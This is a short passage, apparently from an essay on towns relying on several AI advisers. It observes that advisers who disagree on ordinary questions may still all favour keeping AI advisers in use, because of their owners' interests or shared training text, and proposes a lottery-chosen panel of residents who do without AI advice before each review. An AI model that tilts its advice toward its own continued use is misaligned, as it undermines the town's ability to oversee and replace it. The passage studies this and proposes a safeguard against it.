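This works as long as the advisers have different biases on the question being decided. They may well criticise each other's advice about dams while all favouring the continued use of AI advisers, either because their owners depend on it or because they were trained on the same text. The town would need to hear from people who don't rely on any of them when it decides whether to keep using AI advisers. It could ensure there are such people by choosing a panel of residents by lot and paying them to go without an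 AI adviser for a year before each review.
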